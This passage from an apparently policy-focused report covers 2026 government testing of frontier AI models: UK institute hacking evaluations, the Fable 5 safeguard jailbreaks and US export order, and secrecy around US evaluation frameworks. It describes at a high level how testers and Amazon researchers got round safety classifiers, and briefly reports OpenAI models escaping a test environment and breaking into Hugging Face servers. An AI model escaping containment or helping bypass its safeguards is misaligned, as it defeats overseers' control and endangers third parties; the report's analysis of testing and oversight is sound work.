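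Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models had been, and that its advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The AI Security Institute later went beyond simulations and reported that a frontier model had found a five-step attack on a cloud system for under £150 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. This makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but does not confirm the number.

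### Checking an alarm and checking a reassurance

Poor elicitation, such as a clumsy prompt or a small budget, can only make a model's score too low. It can therefore make a reassuring claim look true, but it does less harm when the claim is alarming. One complete run of The Last Ones, for example, proves that the model can complete it.

The institute's ranges had no defenders, which weakens its confirmation of Anthropic's warning more than it would have weakened a finding that the model was harmless. A model that can't take over an undefended network would probably fail against a defended one, so the ranges would have been a fairly strong check on a reassuring claim. Success on an undefended network reveals much less about how the model would do against a defended one.

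A company may gain from an alarming claim as well as from a reassuring one, but withholding a model reduces sales. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's view that a general release would have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, but objects that he gave no source for the figure. Anthropic also gave up only some of the sales, since it planned to charge partners after their free use ran out. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. Neither these facts nor a test of the model can establish Anthropic's motive. The useful result for a legislator is that the model really could carry out long attacks, whatever the company hoped to gain by announcing it.

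The institute also stood to gain from a dramatic result, which would bring it attention and help justify its budget. However, it published the limits of its test alongside the scores.

### What governments did with the result

Two days after the institute published, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, and the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to British business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited the test as evidence that the model was "substantially more capable" at attack than any the institute had previously assessed. It asked boards to discuss cyber risk, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. It also said the institute gave government an "independently verified" assessment.

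The letter went to firms that would never see the model, and they probably had more reason to trust a public body's finding than Anthropic's word. The letter advised ordinary precautions, which were sound whether or not the model was exceptional.

Officials described the result in different ways. The institute's phrase was "a step up". On 21 April the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), called the model "incrementally more capable" but later referred to a clear escalation.

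Ministers also overstated the findings. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, but the institute's estimate was 4.7 months and covered only the length of self-contained hacking tasks. On 22 April, in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) repeated as fact that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and a little later mentioned that the institute had tested it. Six days later, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that Anthropic had announced a model able to discover novel vulnerabilities and that the institute "tested and verified those claims". The institute had verified a different claim, so listeners who trusted it would have wrongly believed that the government had checked the model's ability to discover novel vulnerabilities.

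The result also had diplomatic uses. Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and promised to publish best practice on testing in July. Financial authorities reacted to the model more than to the test. German banks consulted their authorities about the risks. Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). In May, without citing the institute, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned in a joint statement published by the FCA that current models already outperformed a skilled human practitioner.

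In Parliament, ministers used the test to argue for keeping the voluntary system. When MPs asked for enforceable rules on 20 May, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the institute for working with developers before release, including on Mythos, according to the official record on Westminster Brief. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had just pointed out that such testing had not stopped another company's model, Grok, from producing over three million sexualised images. In June, after a US order took the successor model Mythos 5 off the market, a peer asked for statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the institute had tested the models, that the government had advised companies on what to do, and that existing regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own sectors.

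## Claude Fable 5: a US order, a new filter and a verdict the developer reported

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer such a model to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. Two months later it decided it could, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. That day it also gave its Project Glasswing partners the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The safeguards were now the only difference between what any customer could buy and the kind of model Anthropic had been withholding, so Anthropic's claim about how well they would work was the one that mattered.

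The safeguards work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe monitors Fable 5's internal activity to screen all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the request. The older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic made the filters strict on purpose. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported complaints from security researchers that the filters stopped even harmless requests, such as reading a blog post.

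### What the testers had found by 9 June

Anthropic said in its launch post that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. It said other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

The system card includes the institute's account of that progress. Anthropic gave the institute the final launch version of its hacking safeguards to attack however it chose. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete a long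 attack. They were still modifying the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale.

The institute called these results interim. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned readers not to use the hours to rank Fable 5's safeguards against those of other models. Similar figures had been published for other models. In May, The Star reported that the same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to Computer Weekly, the institute had also said earlier that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, and that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

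Anthropic made a comparison anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued three days after the launch, named the UK institute among the testers and then said that the tests showed Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. The institute's test can't support that. Other evidence in the system card does, up to a point:

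- Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, against 57% with Opus 4.8.
- A partner that Anthropic does not name rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests and got no harmful answers. The UK testers, who developed their own attack, needed a few hours to get some.

The bug bounty was weaker evidence than the launch post suggested. The public competition, which accounts for the 1,000 hours and about 100,000 attempts, targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions. Contestants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but not in the launch post.

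In the card's one claim specific enough for a test to contradict, Anthropic said it expected its classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether the UK result contradicts this depends on what counts as holding up. The testers got answers to single questions within hours, but after about two days they had no reliable way to run a complete attack. Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades". That is close to Anthropic's stated aim, which was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

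The institute also tested early versions of Mythos 5 to see what the model could do without the safeguards. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, matching the newer Mythos Preview, but did not complete Cooling Tower. The institute also used a new range called "Doing Life", which simulates a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic defences. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though no model had completed the range. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's filters would therefore have had a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic had declined to sell in April.

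### The order of 12 June

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter and that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called.

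Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not explain the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

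The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said the company had received no details to act on, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said publicly that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Fox Business also reported that officials had told the company beforehand that this release would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week before the launch.

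Neither institute can stop a release, but the Commerce Department used export law to stop this one. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said the technique had turned up a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

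Anthropic had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. She called the order misguided and wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. Kahn (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

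About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). But Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the others probably relied on her account and Anthropic's.

The argument holds for the outputs in the report, since an attacker gains little by tricking Fable 5 into finding a flaw that cheaper models will find on request. But officials had reason to worry about what the same bypass would produce on harder targets, and the Amazon report may not show that. Moussouris said the researchers had used deliberately insecure code. If the flaws were easy to spot, weak and strong models would score alike on them, even if the strong models were better at finding harder ones.

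An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is worse than the same gap in a weaker model's because it exposes a more capable model. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, similarly argued that Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release to the public without safeguards, so if those were easy to bypass, the risk was foreseeable and serious enough that a government might well step in.

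Fox Business went further and reported that the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said that it had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Testers could check which claim is right by applying the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models mostly can't, and seeing whether Fable 5 then performed like Mythos 5 or like the weaker models. Anthropic has such tasks, including a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Its post of 30 June reports how weaker models did on Amazon's tasks, but not how Fable 5 with the bypass did on hard ones.

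Some press coverage left out who had done the comparison. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after "testing confirmed" that weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic had written "our testing", and dropping "our" makes the developer's claim read like a government finding.

### The new filter and the US centre's verdict

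On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after what *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) calls a cyber review. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, in close contact with the government, to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

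Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique. Anthropic also says the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before, which is roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

In the same passage, Anthropic writes that the US centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that means what it appears to mean, it is a remarkable change from 2024, when the institutes concluded in their own report that testers could routinely get past the safeguards of an earlier Claude.

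It is hard to tell what "extraordinarily strong" means, because Anthropic gives no success rate, number of hours or description of what the centre's researchers tried. The phrase might mean stronger than other companies' safeguards, or strong enough to keep out a skilled and patient attacker, and a model could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. The word "agree" suggests that the phrase was Anthropic's and that the researchers assented to it. They may have added reservations. Such reservations can matter a great deal. In its paragraphs of the system card, the UK institute withdraws most of the comparisons that a reader might otherwise have drawn.

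The centre's view probably reached the public through Anthropic because the centre could no longer publish it. Days after the executive order of 2 June, administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety. This is no reason to disbelieve the verdict. The Commerce Department could have corrected a false report of what its own staff thought, and its decision to lift its order fits with the verdict. But by 30 June both parties had reason to call the matter closed, since Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and the department needed grounds for reversing itself. Anthropic's post also promised government testers more of its staff and computing.

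A reader can check rather little of this:

- The cost of the new filter is visible to anyone who uses Fable 5 for coding and counts the harmless requests it blocks.
- The 99% figure and the comparison with weaker models both depend on the Amazon report, which Anthropic shared privately.
- The centre's verdict depends on tests that Anthropic's post does not describe.
- The UK result is available in the institute's own words, with its caveats, but on page 66 of a company document of more than 300 pages.

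Researchers can try to break the safeguards and report what they find to Anthropic through a programme it opened after the episode. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian centre, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not test the models.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the quarrel arose because nobody had an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of one, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no consequence, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

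- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets the minimum rating. Assessors may give a higher one, for example if nobody can repair the weakness soon.

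Capability gain matters more than the other factors, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that finding would presumably rate zero too, however easy it was to reproduce.

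Much therefore depends on the comparison with other models, and in June Anthropic relied on its own comparison. Government institutes are well placed to make one because they already run reference models on the same tasks. The Amazon case shows another difficulty with the draft. If the people who discover a jailbreak try it only on easy code, they will have shown little capability gain, and the rating will be low unless an assessor uses the discretion to raise it. Any given jailbreak of Fable 5 will also be rated less serious as other companies release stronger models with weaker safeguards.

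Along with the scale, Anthropic listed what its filters should stop. The list includes developing exploits, and the company says it blocks their automatic generation. Yet it had described the behaviour in the Amazon report, which included one piece of exploit code, as routine defensive work. Anthropic did call the behaviour a borderline case for its safeguards, and a short demonstration is far from a usable weapon. Still, given Anthropic's own list, it was not absurd for an official to be alarmed by that output.

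### Why earlier testing did not settle the matter

Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers in the weeks before launch to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A report from one outside company then led to the release being reversed in about a day.

The UK institute acknowledged that its test was short, and more time would probably have produced a stronger attack. But the test was long enough to show that Fable 5 could be made to help with vulnerabilities, because the institute got answers from it about finding and exploiting them. Anthropic published this result on launch day, 9 June. The US government's alarm on 12 June also concerned cybersecurity.

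The outside tests also had a different focus from the Amazon research. Anthropic set most of its testers tasks such as building ransomware, exploiting vulnerabilities or taking over a target system, and its headline result was the absence of a universal jailbreak. The Amazon researchers got their results with requests that resembled a defender's ordinary work. One outside tester, a company called ALICE, could not get the model to complete any of the set tasks, but it had noticed inconsistent blocking of marginal cases that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic treats much of this area as a safety margin, where its filters block many requests as a precaution and a leak is not a serious failure. That may be a sensible way to build a filter, but officials who had heard that the safeguards were very strong could easily take any leak as proof that they were not.

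It is less clear whether officials ignored the tests. Axios' account of the 24 hours before the order mentions neither institute. Cai and Haslett name the Treasury Secretary, the White House cyber director and the chief of staff among the participants in the discussions. These officials may have received the centre's views privately. Anthropic does not say when the centre tested the original safeguards. If the centre tested them before the launch and thought them extraordinarily strong, its opinion did not prevent the order. If it tested them only afterwards, the model, which was the first test case for the executive order, went on sale before the government's main AI testers had reached a view on its safeguards.

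The most likely explanation is that nobody had decided in advance which test results would justify action. The White House, Anthropic and the UK institute all accepted that users could partly get round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had said so at the launch. They disagreed about whether a partial bypass justified taking the model away from everyone. Anthropic wrote that withdrawing models on that basis across the industry would essentially halt new releases, which is probably true, since the UK institute had found a way round every system it tested. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government first. Neither position depends much on how many hours the testers had.

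Claude Opus 5, a later model, is better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic says it has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they now permit some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

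## The United States stops publishing its results

Other agencies were building a new, largely classified system for testing models when a reported instruction kept the US centre from publishing its own verdict on Fable 5. That system is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

### What the order says

The third section of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things.

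The first is to build "a classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. Read narrowly, that phrase covers only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as covering individual models too, which would mean the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

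The second task is to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so public release may come later.

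Thirty days is still long compared with the earlier cases, and the figure in an earlier draft of the order was reportedly 90.

The order also says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 ten days later showed developers who might decline the voluntary review that the government has other ways to act against a model.

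The order does not name the US centre, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The benchmark covers hacking but not biology, and it measures what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold. The dispute over Fable 5 was about safeguards, so the benchmark alone would not have settled it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

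The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### The instruction to the centre

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally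 and working with other agencies.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and other early coverage, such as Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, repeated its account without independent confirmation. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November supported the account, saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the pause, which was tied to an order with a 60-day deadline, had lasted five months.

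The centre had published only a few of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

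Several of the centre's recent public reports had covered Chinese models. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited two on DeepSeek models and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The halt was not complete, since a test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still appeared. For American models, the main loss was the chance of a report in the centre's own words, like those it had published on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

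That leaves the developers to report the results, if anyone does. A developer has good reason to mention a favourable assessment at launch, as Anthropic did, and can leave out an unfavourable one. A legislator who reads only the favourable assessments can't tell whether they are typical.

### A finished framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. The official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

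Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and on 4 August White House staff went through the final version with a group of companies. Some of its contents leaked the same day, through people whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) did not name:

- The framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
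- It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the public release, which would avoid the problem the institutes had with the early version of o1. However, open-weight models are excluded, and no government can recall those after release.

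The leaks did not cover how the government would report the results. On 3 August, a White House official did not answer Rozen's questions about this or about what measures the tests would use.

The secrecy also affects competition between developers. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the text published. A company that knows the rules can plan its launches around them, while a smaller rival can't be sure whether its next model is covered. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covered, who had a copy, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters to the UK institute.

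### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. According to its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the government's procedure for choosing who gets early access, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. It also asked for the legal basis of the framework and of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under the same order.

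The complaint gave two reasons for urgency. The legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them without knowing how the clearinghouse worked. New frontier models were also coming out every few weeks or months, and each could go through the secret review before a court ruled.

The first documents arrived in mid-September, 132 pages with almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reached an agreement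 with the government in September.

The government's answer to the narrower request came on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and it withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the index, which describes each record without revealing it:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
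|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming cleared trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The index shows that officials had been clearing partners for early access to a covered model since late June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so the review is in use. It also shows that the government offers a draft of the order itself as the record of its legal authority for the scheme. It lists nothing that describes the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

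The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited applies only to properly classified material, but in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have since classified all or part of it, but Bot Mutiny's description of the letter includes no explanation for the change. The claim of internal deliberation also looks weak, because the document was finished and officials had already gone through it with companies. The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages, since it says it derived the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

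A judge can inspect such records in private to test these claims, although courts usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of early November.

### Who the centre answers to

In the autumn the White House also moved to bring the centre's staff closer to it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the change was due to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, before both the order and the halt.

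The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November, when two former officials told it that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people and leave unclear how formal the arrangement is, but in both the centre is moving towards White House supervision. Cairncross would be supervising a centre that he had reportedly helped to silence, and his office is the first defendant in the lawsuit over the framework.

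Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings could be altered or softened to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued more broadly in June that the administration's gutting of agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

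Others argued that closeness to the president could give the centre more standing and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because testers are more likely to be heard if they report to the officials who decide whether a model stays on the market. The order had left the centre out, and some officials told the Journal that the order was giving a new group work the centre already did.

Both views could be right, because the centre could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. Publishing its results would help outsiders tell the two apart. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so detailed that a softened conclusion would have contradicted the report's own numbers. If a report stays inside the government, outsiders can't see whether anyone changed it.

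### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is stronger in 2026 than in 2024 because the models are much more dangerous. A criminal who read a table of hacking scores in 2024 would have learned that no model was much use. Once models could take over a simulated company network on their own, a criminal would learn from a detailed report which one to try to misuse, which stages of an attack it could handle without help and how much computing to buy.

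Some tests may also contain secrets. The NSA can contribute knowledge of weaknesses and methods that no company has, and a test built on that knowledge could reveal it, even through the pattern of a model's successes and failures. If a threshold were published, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. A published list of trusted partners would show hostile governments which organisations had early access to the most capable models and were therefore worth breaking into.

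Secrecy may also be necessary to get access to companies' models. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service noted that companies that join may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards. A company that expected its answers to be published might decline to take part. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two of the leading developers were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make them even more cautious.

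These are good reasons to withhold test questions, methods and partners' names, and sometimes to delay a score until a developer has fixed a problem. They are weaker reasons to withhold every conclusion, as the jailbreak success rates published in 2024 showed. The UK institute kept publishing results on some of the same companies' models, so an attacker looking for the model that is best at hacking can read those. Withholding the American results therefore mainly protects findings from tests that only American agencies can run.

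Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The UK institute's first report on Mythos Preview understated the model, and the public could see this because the institute also published its second test. When a test is classified, only people with access to the results can notice such a mistake, and they might have no reason to look.

Protect Democracy pointed to a different example, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluation groups, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. Detailed disclosure was evidently possible in that case, but the reports covered an attack that was over, which is less sensitive than describing what an unreleased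 model could do next.

The arguments for secrecy apply poorly to the framework's procedural rules. An attacker gains very little from knowing how a company applies for review or which office signs off, but legislators need those facts to judge whether the review is serious.

### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the tests will stay classified and asks who should check the people running them. In an October 2026 article for the Federation, Mingyan Liu argued that no outside party with the right expertise could catch errors, because the NSA director holds both roles.

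Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are nonprofit or university-run laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Liu also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

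The proposal answers much of the security argument, because the assessors could see everything without making it public. It would take extra time and money, and a second assessor would use up some of the 30 days. Liu thinks this is manageable because the laboratories already have contracts and facilities.

The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of these laboratories' work, and the assessors would be judging a standard that the NSA's director had set. They could probably still catch a badly designed test or a mistaken score, since technical staff have professional reasons to report one, but they would be less able to resist a White House that wanted a particular answer. Unless their conclusions reached Congress or the public, outsiders would know only that a second body had looked.

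### What Congress can see

The order doesn't require agencies to send results to Congress, even in classified form, but it doesn't forbid them to. Members of Congress can read classified material without the formal clearance their staff need. The intelligence committees, which oversee the NSA, are legally entitled to be kept informed of intelligence activities, but it is less clear whether testing a company's model counts as one. Either way, a committee could ask for a closed briefing or try to compel one.

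There is no public sign that any committee has received the results. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that, as of 1 September, Congress had not seen the rules either. Members began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were still seeking answers. Members could have been briefed privately, but it would be odd for them to keep demanding a document they had already read.

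In April, before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic met members of the House Homeland Security Committee to discuss their most advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped to ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions". That may well be true, but the answers come from the companies whose claims the government's tests are supposed to check.

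Even a full classified briefing would only partly solve this. A member of Congress who learned that a model had failed a test could press officials in private, but could not normally cite the result in a public hearing or use it to explain a vote. Congress could require a classified report on each covered model with a short unclassified summary, as it already does for other security matters. In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service raised the larger question of whether to keep the voluntary approach or legally require some models to be tested before release.

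## DeepSeek and Kimi K3: testing models without the developer's agreement

In July 2026, the US centre released evaluations of two Chinese models, about a month after officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. Chinese companies publish the parameters, or weights, of many of their best models, so an institute can test those models without permission.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, a strong open-weight model that had cost little to train. President Trump's AI Action Plan required the US centre to evaluate frontier models from China. On 30 September the centre published the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

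The centre's staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

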